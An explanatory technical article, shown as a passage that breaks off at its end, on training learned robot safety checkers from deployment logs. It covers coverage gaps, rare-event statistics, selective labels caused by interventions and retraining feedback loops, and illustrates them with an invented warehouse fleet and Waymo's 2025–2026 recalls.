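# Training Robot Safety Checkers on Deployment Logs: Coverage Gaps, Selection Bias and Feedback Loops

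## Learned safety checkers and the logs they are trained on

A safety checker is a separate component that monitors a robot's policy, the model or program that chooses the robot's actions, and can warn, stop or override it. Older checkers follow fixed rules, such as stopping the robot when an object comes within a set distance. Many newer ones are machine-learning models, and deployment logs are a convenient source of training data for them. These logs record a working robot's sensor readings, actions, alarms, interventions and outcomes. An intervention is any act by a checker or a person that stops or replaces the policy's action.

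Robots get this second component because learned policies fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector that later systems build on, reported VLA success rates of 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. The underlying cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the training data was collected and those in which the robot is used. New lighting or an unusual combination of objects can be enough to make a policy fail.

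More training data may not solve this problem. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that everyday surroundings vary so much that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation its policy cannot handle, however large the training set. Agia points to autonomous driving, where reliability has come from many mechanisms around the driving model. For example, the driverless-taxi company Waymo builds separate checking components.

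### Kinds of checker

A failure monitor follows one episode, meaning one attempt at a task or one manoeuvre from start to recorded end, and keeps a running score of how likely the attempt is to fail. The detector in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal activations. When a VLA is failing, these tend to drift into the same region whatever the task, so a small network can learn to recognise that region. If the score climbs too high, the robot aborts or a person takes over. Such monitors take little computation. The one in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond policy call. Other monitors ignore the task and check only the surroundings. In the factory system of *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network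 predicts from 3D scans which regions the robot might hit, and the robot slows down accordingly.

Safety critics estimate future danger, including danger not yet visible in the present scene. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual definition of a feasible state, which is one from which at least one policy could respect the safety constraint at every later step. All other states are infeasible. For example, a cart rolling towards a wall too fast to stop is in an infeasible state well before it hits the wall. The critic can estimate the worst future violation from recorded data alone. A related model in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) estimates whether a humanoid could still stop safely. Its risk estimates rise while the robot picks up and places objects and fall during steady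 walking.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and can replace an action. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review designs that rely on a backup manoeuvre, such as braking. In the simplest design, the filter simulates the policy for one control interval and the backup after that. If the whole simulated path is safe and ends somewhere the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely, the filter allows the policy's action; otherwise the backup runs. One drawback is that the filter may reject an action when continuing with the policy would have been safe, because it tests only the backup after the first interval. Learned filters replace the simulation with a model trained on logged transitions labelled safe or unsafe.

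Offline critics grade recordings and do not intervene while the robot is moving. The critic in *FLORA* (2026) scores each episode from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success), and its uses include deployment monitoring and data filtering. Other checkers can be trained on critics' grades, so the critics' weaknesses matter. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that the best critics are good at sorting whole episodes, but none reliably detects a setback partway through an episode. Broken constraints are the hardest case, because an object put down in the wrong place looks like progress unless the critic compares its destination with the instruction.

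### Scores, thresholds and errors

In all these designs, the checker computes a risk score s(x, a), where x is the state (what the sensors report about the robot and its surroundings) and a is the action the policy proposes. A higher score means more danger. The outcome y is 1 for a failure such as a collision and 0 otherwise. The checker compares the score with a threshold τ, and its decision is "stop" if s ≥ τ and "allow" if s < τ. Stopping may mean braking, slowing or calling a person. A failure monitor computes a new score at every time step and raises its alarm the first time the score reaches τ, so a single high score flags the whole episode.

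| Measure | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, f | Share of episodes that would have succeeded but trigger an alarm | P(s ≥ τ, given y = 0) |
| Miss rate, m | Share of failing episodes with no alarm | P(s < τ, given y = 1) |
| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | P(s of a failure > s of a success) |

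Robotics papers usually call f the false-positive rate and report 1 − m as the true-positive rate. Lowering the threshold τ reduces misses but adds false alarms. AUROC needs no threshold because it measures only how well the scores rank episodes, which is why *FailureSpot* (2026) and most similar papers report it. In *SAFE*, the better of two detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks in simulation.

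AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time, so a monitor that raises its alarm after the robot has dropped a cup can score as well as one that raises it before. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms at or before the moment of failure, and limit the comparison to false-alarm rates of up to 40%. On their real robot, the score was 47.6% for familiar tasks and 25.8% for a task held out of training. Random alarms would score roughly 20% or less, so early warning on new tasks was weak.

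### From log to checker

Small technical choices in how a log is recorded have lasting effects. In *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, Klein and Jeong (2026) published the log of a transport robot that worked nine eight-hour shifts in a Stockholm laboratory. It holds 1,382 jobs, 19,352 dispatch events and 140,386 robot-state records. Each state record gives position, speed, battery charge, diagnostics and, where it applies, a reason for being stuck, and each job has an outcome and a reason for ending. The software queried the robot once a second but stored a record only when something had changed, so the log has rows for only about 54% of the working seconds. A model that treated the rows as evenly spaced would get speeds and waiting times wrong. The published tables also contain no camera images, so a checker trained on them could not learn what an obstacle looks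 like.

Next, someone decides which records to keep. Klein and Jeong removed about 2% of the state records because they contained impossible values, and left out a tenth shift that a software bug had spoiled. They deliberately kept the timeouts and blocked paths, which a team collecting data mainly to train a policy might have discarded. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that reviews recordings and admits the good ones to a policy's training set. In a test on 500 recordings, of which experts had rejected 194, the system admitted 2.1% of the rejected ones, while a general vision-language model that graded the video directly admitted 16%. A failed grasp is often useless as a demonstration but valuable as a warning example, so a log curated for the policy may contain too few of the failures the checker needs. The system does keep rejected recordings for failure analysis.

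Labelling supplies y. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a training run with 96 robots in which human operators marked whether each episode had succeeded. Software can now do much of this work. Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to label their videos for about one cent per failed episode, and *TOPReward* (2026) reaches an AUROC of 0.965 on 279 recorded attempts with an off-the-shelf vision-language model. But automatic graders can make odd mistakes. *Robometer* (2026) reports that a rival grader often gave full marks to a robot handling the wrong object.

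A label for the whole episode doesn't show when the failure happened. *Foresight* (2026) gives every time step the episode's label, so the early seconds of a failed attempt count as failure even if nothing has gone wrong yet, although the training gives extra weight to early detection. Podolinsky and colleagues label the moment of failure as well and discard everything after it, reasoning that later footage teaches a model what a failed attempt looks like, which doesn't help it predict one. On task types absent from training, their early-detection score was 30% higher than that of a *SAFE* detector. Other teams take labels from human takeovers.

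Fitting the risk score is the most routine step. One version of the *SAFE* detector is a small recurrent network that reads the policy's activations in order and outputs a score s between 0 and 1. Training reduces a penalty of −log s at each step of a failed episode and −log(1 − s) at each step of a successful one. On its own, this pushes the score towards the frequency of failure among similar training examples, so *SAFECAST* (2026) interprets it as the estimated risk that the episode will eventually fail. That interpretation is valid only to the extent that the training data resemble deployment data. *SAFE*'s real-robot tests used 30 successes and 30 failures per task, a 50% failure rate that would be unacceptable in a deployed fleet.

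Designers usually set the threshold τ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses τ from the scores of episodes held out of training. The common version uses only successful episodes and picks τ so that at most a chosen share of new successes, say 5%, will set off an alarm. It does not limit the share of failures the checker misses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate on dangerous actions instead. They used 598 held-out hazards and allowed a miss rate of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11, they set τ to the 11th-lowest score. In tests on a simulated ball in a maze, their filters accepted about 2% of hazards, but they also refused between 16 and 32% of safe actions, depending on which internal representation the filter used.

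Both versions assume that new episodes come from the same mix of conditions as the held-out ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results, and a conformal threshold belongs with statistical support. Podolinsky and colleagues show how much the assumption of matching conditions matters. They set limits on both false alarms and late or missing alarms, and their method gives no threshold when the data cannot support both limits. Where it gave one, the limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of runs, depending on the target.

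A deployed checker's decisions have physical consequences. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the arm's joints, giving up the task for safety. Without that stop, 83 of 180 runs with a deliberately introduced fault left the safe region. Even with it, the arm left the region within 35 to 39 steps under some faults, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

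The cycle then repeats. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) retrained the policy and checker after each round of work on all the data collected. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides each round of such a loop into four steps: collect, curate, train, and either accept the new version or keep the old one based on an evaluation. Computing time is hardly an obstacle for the checker, since the monitor of Podolinsky and colleagues trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card.

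### Why teams use logs, and a warehouse example

Logs are attractive training data because they record robots working in real, cluttered spaces. In the Stockholm laboratory, for example, staff walked across the robot's path and blocked it. Logs are also plentiful. Amazon reports operating more than a million robots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Since the fleet produces logs anyway, the extra cost is mostly storage and labelling. *Physical AI* observes that learning from a robot's own experience has worked best where success is easy to detect, as in grasping, where the robot can tell whether it is holding the object. Collisions are also easy to detect, since a bump sensor can record them.

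The worked example uses an invented warehouse fleet whose robots make 100,000 aisle crossings a month. Each crossing is one episode, and the collision figures assume that no checker intervenes.

| Place | Crossings per month | Chance of collision | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisles | 89,900 | 0.1% | about 90 |
| Blind corners | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Past a low trailer that the sensors pick up poorly | 100 | 20% | 20 |
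| All | 100,000 | 0.21% | about 210 |

Failures this rare change what an alarm means. If π is the share of episodes that would fail, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are right = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

If a checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 95% of its alarms are correct on test data that are half failures. In the warehouse, the same error rates produce 189 correct alarms and about 4,990 false ones a month, so fewer than 4 alarms in 100 are correct. Staff who face that ratio will want to raise the alarm threshold, which makes the checker miss more failures.

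Training on the fleet's own logs brings three further problems: missing cases, distorted labels, and data that the checker itself has shaped.

Missing cases are a problem of coverage, the extent to which the logs contain the situations, actions and failures that the checker will have to judge. The trailer accounts for one in a thousand crossings but nearly one in ten collisions. If the team saves storage by training on a random 1% of a month's crossings, it can expect one trailer crossing and probably no trailer collisions. Poor performance on trailer crossings is also easy to overlook, because a checker that missed every trailer collision but caught all the others would still stop 190 of 210 collisions, a miss rate of under 10%.

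Interventions distort the labels. When a checker halts a robot at a blind corner, the log shows a stop and no collision, but not whether the robot would have collided had it continued. Statisticians call such records selective labels, meaning that they give the outcome only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. Entering y = 0 for every stop counts prevented collisions as successes, and entering y = 1 counts false alarms as failures. Dropping the stopped crossings removes many of the most dangerous moments from the data. This causes selection bias, which is error that arises because the recorded or labelled cases are not a fair sample of the cases of interest.

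The checker's decisions also affect the data it is next trained on, creating a feedback loop. Suppose it stops most robots at blind corners in March. The March log then contains few completed crossings there and few collisions, so a checker retrained in April on that log alone has little evidence that blind corners are dangerous. Its risk scores for them may fall below τ, in which case it would let robots through and collisions would resume.

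## Failures the logs do not contain

A deployment log can lack a failure for several reasons, and logging for longer fixes only some of them. Selective labels, which arise when a stop cuts an episode short, are a separate problem.

| Why the failure is missing | Warehouse example | Does more of the same logging help? |
|---|---|---|
| The event is rare | Collision with the low trailer | Yes, slowly |
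| The robots have not worked in that place or condition | An outdoor yard in snow | No |
| The policy never takes the action | Full speed at a blind corner | No |
| Nothing triggers a recording | A scrape too gentle for the bump sensor | No, unless the trigger changes |
| Sensors or perception software miss the hazard | A trailer bed below the laser scanner's beam | It adds collisions but not their visible cause |

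### Rare events

In the invented warehouse, the low trailer causes 20 collisions in 100,000 crossings, so the probability p of a trailer collision is 0.0002 per crossing. If crossings are independent, the probability that n crossings include no trailer collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% sample of one month, or 1,000 crossings, this is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, the team needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998), or about 15,000 crossings. One example is rarely enough for training, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 78,500 crossings, which is more than three weeks of work for the whole fleet.

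The same formula gives the most that a clean record can prove. Suppose a log of n crossings contains no trailer collision. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 15,000 clean crossings, the bound is 3/15,000, or 2 in 10,000. This equals the trailer's true rate, so even a clean log of that length could not rule out a hazard that occurs at that rate.

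The bound is much looser for trailer crossings. Only about 15 of the 15,000 crossings go past the trailer, and if none of them ended in a collision, the upper bound on the collision probability for such a crossing is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. The log would still contain nearly 30 collisions from open aisles and blind corners, so it would not look short of failures. Estimating how many kinds of failure nobody has seen yet requires other statistical methods.

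These formulas assume independent crossings with a constant chance of collision, but real hazards tend to cluster. If the trailer is in the building for only one week a month, a log from the other three weeks will contain no trailer collisions, however many crossings it covers.

*Driving to Safety*, a much-quoted 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars to calculate how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Other comparisons in the report need hundreds of billions of miles.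 Paddock said at the time, in remarks published by GlobalSpec, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, less than half a percent of the smaller target. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, and that test driving alone could not supply the evidence.

Ten years later, Waymo is close to the smaller target, reporting 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. But the calculation assumes one unchanging system, and those miles come from a long series of software versions. A fleet that exactly matched the benchmark would record about three deaths in 275 million miles. That low rate is reassuring about the fleet, but it gives a checker almost no fatal crashes to learn from.

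### Places and conditions outside past operation

The n in the rule of three counts only trials under the conditions of interest. If the warehouse robots have never worked in the yard, n is zero for the yard, and the log cannot be used to put an upper limit on the risk there. The number of trials also falls quickly when conditions are combined. Ten kinds of load, ten floor surfaces and ten lighting conditions make 1,000 combinations, so a month of 100,000 crossings would average 100 per combination if spread evenly. In practice, a few combinations account for most of the work, and many never occur.

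Driving logs can cover a large total distance and still lack whole categories of driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Public freeway rides began only that November, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The 100 million miles therefore included no public freeway service and could provide little evidence of how the cars would treat a closed freeway lane.

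### Actions the policy never takes

If the warehouse policy always slows to walking pace before a blind corner, the log shows only what happens at walking pace. A million more crossings under that policy would not show what happens at full speed. If an updated policy took the corner faster, the checker's prediction would be a guess.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) describes this gap in a safety filter for a robot arm. A control barrier function B assigns each state a safety value, which is positive where the robot can still stay safe indefinitely. The filter accepts an action only if B(next state) ≥ αB(current state), where 0 ≤ α < 1. With α = 0.9, for example, one step can reduce a positive safety value by at most a tenth. The filter then chooses the acceptable action closest to the policy's proposal, so it needs reliable values for many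 candidate actions.

Those values come from a safety critic, Q(z, a), which estimates how safe the robot will remain if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as it can. The "latent" state z is a compressed description of the camera images. The critic usually learns from steps stored while a safety policy, trained only to avoid failure, acts inside a learned simulator. The arm's task is to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag, so the stored steps contain few examples of dragging or lifting it, even though the critic has to evaluate those actions in use.

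The fix is to fill half the store with steps from a policy that attempts the task. Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data on a real arm, using a scripted lift that always spilled the sweets when no filter intervened. When the critic was trained only on the safety policy's steps, the filtered arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. The arm broke the safety constraint less often with the mixed data, and slid the bag along the table. The test was small, with ten trajectories shown for each method, so the 20% figure is rough.

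The paper's main result is a rise in safe task completion from 38% to 80%, over 60 trials per method. It compares the full method with a filter that switches abruptly to the safety policy and with a version that has a less smooth barrier, so it does not isolate the benefit of mixed data. The training steps also came from a learned simulator, not a deployment log. The same reasoning applies to a log, though, because a robot that has worked cautiously for a year leaves little evidence about bolder actions. A team that has only the log cannot add the missing data by running another policy in simulation, unless it also has a simulator that it trusts for those actions.

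Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, deal with that more restricted case, in which the recordings are fixed and the robot cannot collect more. Ideally, the barrier value of a state x would satisfy

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions u of B(x′) }

where ℓ(x) is the present safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and x′ is the state that follows action u. A state is then only as safe as its present margin and the best next state within reach. The maximum causes the trouble. The recordings give x′ only for the action that the robot took, so a network would have to guess the value of every other action, and taking the maximum would favour guesses that are too optimistic.

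V-OCBF drops the maximum and uses only the recorded next state. Ordinary regression would then average over good and bad recorded actions and make the barrier too cautious. Tayal and colleagues therefore use the expectile loss, which multiplies the squared error by w when the estimate is too low and by 1 − w when it is too high. Suppose that half the recorded steps from similar states lead to a barrier value of 0 and half to a value of 1. Ordinary regression would give 0.5, while w = 0.9 gives 0.9. The estimate moves towards the value of the best recorded action, without evaluating unrecorded ones.

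If the recordings near a wall contain braking and coasting but no swerving, V-OCBF cannot learn that a swerve would have saved the robot, and may mark a recoverable state as unsafe. It also cannot learn that a swerve with a heavy load would tip the robot over. The missing information about tipping matters more once the filter is running, because the filter then has to compare actions. It predicts their effects with a model of the robot's motion that the team fitted to the same recordings, and it can consider any action within the motors' limits. It stays as close as it can to the action the original policy proposes, which limits its reliance on unsupported predictions if that policy resembles the recorded behaviour. The barrier does not provide this protection if the policy behaves differently.

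The experiments support the restriction on training. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding a fixed obstacle, 98.3% of episodes were safe with V-OCBF, compared with 48.9% for a policy that only imitated the recordings. When the team also used the learned motion model to train the barrier, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.6%. Tayal and colleagues attribute the drop to actions outside the recorded set. They add that the barrier has no formal guarantee because of approximation errors.

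### Events that trigger no recording

Raw video from a whole fleet takes up a lot of storage, so a robot may keep it only briefly and save a clip when something triggers a recording, such as hard braking, a bump or an alarm. If failures occur in a share p of episodes and the trigger catches a share c of them, it takes about 3/(cp) episodes to have a 95% chance of saving at least one example. When the bump sensor registers only half the trailer collisions, the warehouse team needs 30,000 crossings instead of 15,000. If the sensor always misses a certain kind of collision, c is zero for that kind and the log will never contain an example, however many crossings the team records.

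Choosing clips for retraining is a second filter of the same kind. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an AI "Critic" that searches millions of road miles a week for undesirable driving. Waymo combines the Critic's findings with feedback from riders and communities, extracts the relevant data, labels it automatically and retrains its models. An event that the Critic rates as normal and nobody reports will not reach the training set by this route.

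Driving slowly past a stopped school bus is easy to overlook in this way because it can involve no impact or hard braking. Waymo's monitoring found one such event in September 2025, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. Outside records also helped in Austin, Texas, where the local school district reported several such incidents. The bus in one incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

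### Hazards the sensors do not register

A log can also record a failure without recording its cause. Suppose the warehouse robot's laser scanner sweeps just above the bed of the low trailer. The bump sensor records the collision, so the label is correct, but the scans from the preceding seconds look like an empty aisle. A checker that sees only those scans cannot distinguish the 100 trailer crossings from the 89,900 crossings of open aisles. The 90,000 crossings produce about 110 collisions, so its best risk estimate for any of them is 0.12%, although the true risk beside the trailer is 20%. Collecting more of the same logs would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

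Sometimes the sensors also miss the outcome. Nakamura and colleagues assume that a person can recognise every failure from the robot's own observations. This is reasonable for sweets on a table, but it would not hold if a robot cracked something inside a sealed box. An honest labeller, unable to see the damage, would mark the episode as a success.

Perception software can miss a hazard that the sensors captured, for instance when it fails to recognise a sign in a clear image. If the log keeps only the software's list of detected objects, as a cheaper substitute for video, nobody can recover the sign later. Hazards can also drop out of view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. The car's sensor data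 from that moment would not show the officer.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis show how many failures can still be missing from the logs after a very large amount of driving. US manufacturers must describe safety defects in filings to NHTSA, and for Waymo a recall usually means changing the software or where the cars may drive.

In the first case, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it knew of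 12 police citations between September 25 and November 14. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of such events was higher because the first known one drew no citation.

Rare-event arithmetic is little help here. Waymo states that the behaviour first appeared with the August release. If so, the chance of it was zero over the preceding 100 million miles, and no amount of earlier logging would have captured it. But when NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it judged from the mileage that similar incidents had likely happened before. Both accounts could be right, because passing a stopped bus can have more than one cause.

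Waymo updated every affected car by November 17, 2025, but its cars kept illegally passing school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. In one January incident, the car stopped correctly and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB found that a remote worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A log labeled with the worker's answer would record an active school bus as inactive.

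In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents came after the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Waymo already had recorded examples of the failure when most of these incidents happened, so having a failure in the log was evidently not enough to remove it.

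Flooded roads are a purer example of a rare condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles and software going back to March 2022. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood carried the car into a creek in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on April 4. The company was providing more than half a million trips a week at the time.

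In this case the sensors and perception software worked, and the error was in the response. Waymo's interim remedy kept its vehicles off fast roads at more of the times and places where those roads might flood. That protects people immediately, but the fleet will also collect fewer records of flooded roads, so most of the evidence for a permanent fix will have to come from elsewhere.

Waymo had recently extended its service to freeways when its cars made several different errors at roadworks there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covering 3,871 vehicles, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards,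 had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The 13 events fell on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. They therefore can't be treated as independent trials, because many cars can meet the same closure in one night after months in which none met anything like it.

Waymo installed new software by June 29 and returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents.

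The recalls are good evidence that a system can be unprepared for particular situations even after hundreds of millions of miles, but much weaker evidence about any checker's training data. Waymo runs a separate AI-based safety layer that it says checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The three recall filings treat the driving system as a whole and do not show whether that layer approved the paths past the buses or into the construction zones, or what its developers had trained it on. Its training data may differ greatly from the road log. Waymo's Critic, for example, also reviews tens of billions of simulated miles, so a situation not encountered on the road may have been common in simulation. A recorded failure may also never have entered the layer's training set.

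## Outcomes hidden or altered by interventions

A log can also lack a failure because a checker or a person stepped in first. If the intervention ended the episode, the outcome is missing, which makes this a case of selective labels. If it only changed the robot's behaviour, the log contains an outcome that partly results from the intervention.

The standard example of selective labels comes from criminal courts. Judges decide whether to release defendants on bail based partly on whether they expect them to return for their court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge grants release. The released defendants are not a random sample, since judges tend to release the people they expect to return.

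When a safety checker stops a crossing, the log likewise doesn't show whether that crossing would have ended in a collision. Let D = 1 if a crossing goes ahead and D = 0 if the checker or a person stops it. The team wants P(y = 1, given x), the chance of a collision in situation x without intervention. The log gives P(y = 1, given x and D = 1), the chance among crossings already judged safe enough to continue. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) draws this distinction for human decisions such as bail. A model trained only on the recorded outcomes estimates the second probability.

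### Three ways to label a stopped crossing

In the warehouse example, robots make 10,000 crossings a month at blind corners, and 100 of these would end in a collision if nothing intervened. Suppose a checker stops 80 of those 100, along with 990 of the 9,900 crossings that would have been safe. The log then holds 8,930 completed crossings, 20 of them collisions, and 1,070 stops. The team has to decide what to do with the stops before training on this log.

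| Treatment of the 1,070 stops | Collisions / crossings | Estimated collision rate | Checker's apparent miss rate | Checker's apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 / 8,930 | 0.22% | 100% | 0% |
| Count them as safe | 20 / 10,000 | 0.20% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Count them as collisions | 1,090 / 10,000 | 10.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| True outcomes | 100 / 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 10% |

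Dropping the stops from the data understates the danger by a factor of more than four, and counting them as safe understates it slightly more. Counting them as collisions overstates the danger by a factor of eleven.

The choice also affects how good the checker looks. If the team drops the stops, the only collisions left in the log are ones the checker missed, so it appears to miss every collision. If the team counts the stops as collisions, the checker looks almost perfect, because its own decisions are being used as the correct answers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

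The missing quantity is q, the share of stopped crossings that would have ended in a collision. The true collision rate is

(20 + 1,070q) / 10,000

and the log fixes every number in it except q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the log alone shows only that the rate lies between 0.20% and 10.9%. Here q is 80/1,070, or 7.5%. The team could measure it by letting a small, random share of flagged crossings go ahead, at some risk of damage. Filling in the checker's own risk scores instead would assume that the scores are already right.

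The 20 recorded collisions are also unrepresentative of the 80 prevented ones. If the checker is good at spotting forklifts, most forklift collisions are among the 80, and the 20 mainly involve hazards it fails to recognise. A new checker trained only on completed crossings would then have few forklift collisions to learn from, and repeated retraining can make this problem worse.

### Why reweighting does not recover the missing outcomes

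Selective labels differ from ordinary covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but the risk in each situation stays the same. Suppose 10% of the logged crossings took place at night, and the fleet moves to a schedule with 50% at night. The team can correct the mix by weighting each night crossing by 5 and each day crossing by 0.56. This works because the log contains outcomes for night crossings and a night crossing is equally dangerous under both schedules.

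The equivalent correction for stops is inverse probability weighting, which gives each completed crossing a weight of 1/P(D = 1 | x). If an operator lets through one in four robots with tall loads, chosen at random, each completed crossing with a tall load counts four times. The method requires every kind of case to have some chance of going ahead, a condition called positivity. It also requires that, among cases that look alike in the record, the decision to stop does not depend on anything else that predicts the outcome.

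De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because decision-makers try to predict the same outcome that their decision may hide. The clearest cases therefore always get the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If the courts release nobody in that group, P(D = 1) is zero, so the weight, 1/P(D = 1), is undefined, and there are no released defendants to weight. A model will still produce a risk estimate for the group, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

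A checker with a fixed threshold violates this condition. It stops every crossing with s ≥ τ and allows all the others, so P(D = 1) is always 0 or 1. Each completed crossing therefore gets a weight of 1, and reweighting leaves the log unchanged.

The team might try to avoid this problem by describing crossings more coarsely, for instance only as "blind corner". Of the crossings with that description, 89.3% went ahead, so each completed one gets a weight of 1.12. But the estimated collision rate remains 0.22%, because the same weight applies to collisions and safe crossings. The second condition now fails instead, because the checker picked out the more dangerous crossings using details that the coarse description omits.

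As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the decision itself as a label, but only where experts almost always agree. They fit a second model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of a case going ahead is below a small limit (5% in their tests), they record the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether a child went into care within two years, which the data contain only for cases that a call worker sent for investigation. With the workers' real decisions, the extra labels made almost no difference to overall accuracy, since few of the rejected calls were clear-cut. They then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly rejected many more calls. A model trained only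 on observed outcomes generalised badly to those calls, and a test on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem.

This remedy might suit stops that any competent operator would make, such as halting a robot that is heading for the edge of a loading dock. It would be a mistake at the warehouse's blind corners, where only 7.5% of the stops prevented a collision. Counting all the stops there as collisions would produce the 10.9% estimate again. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open what happens when experts agree because they share a misconception.

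### Human takeovers as failure labels

Many working robots have a human supervisor who can take control, and the software usually records when that happens. Takeovers are attractive as labels because they take no extra work to collect and they mark a specific moment in the episode. They can also reveal mistakes that the final outcome hides, since an attempt that a person rescued ends as a success.

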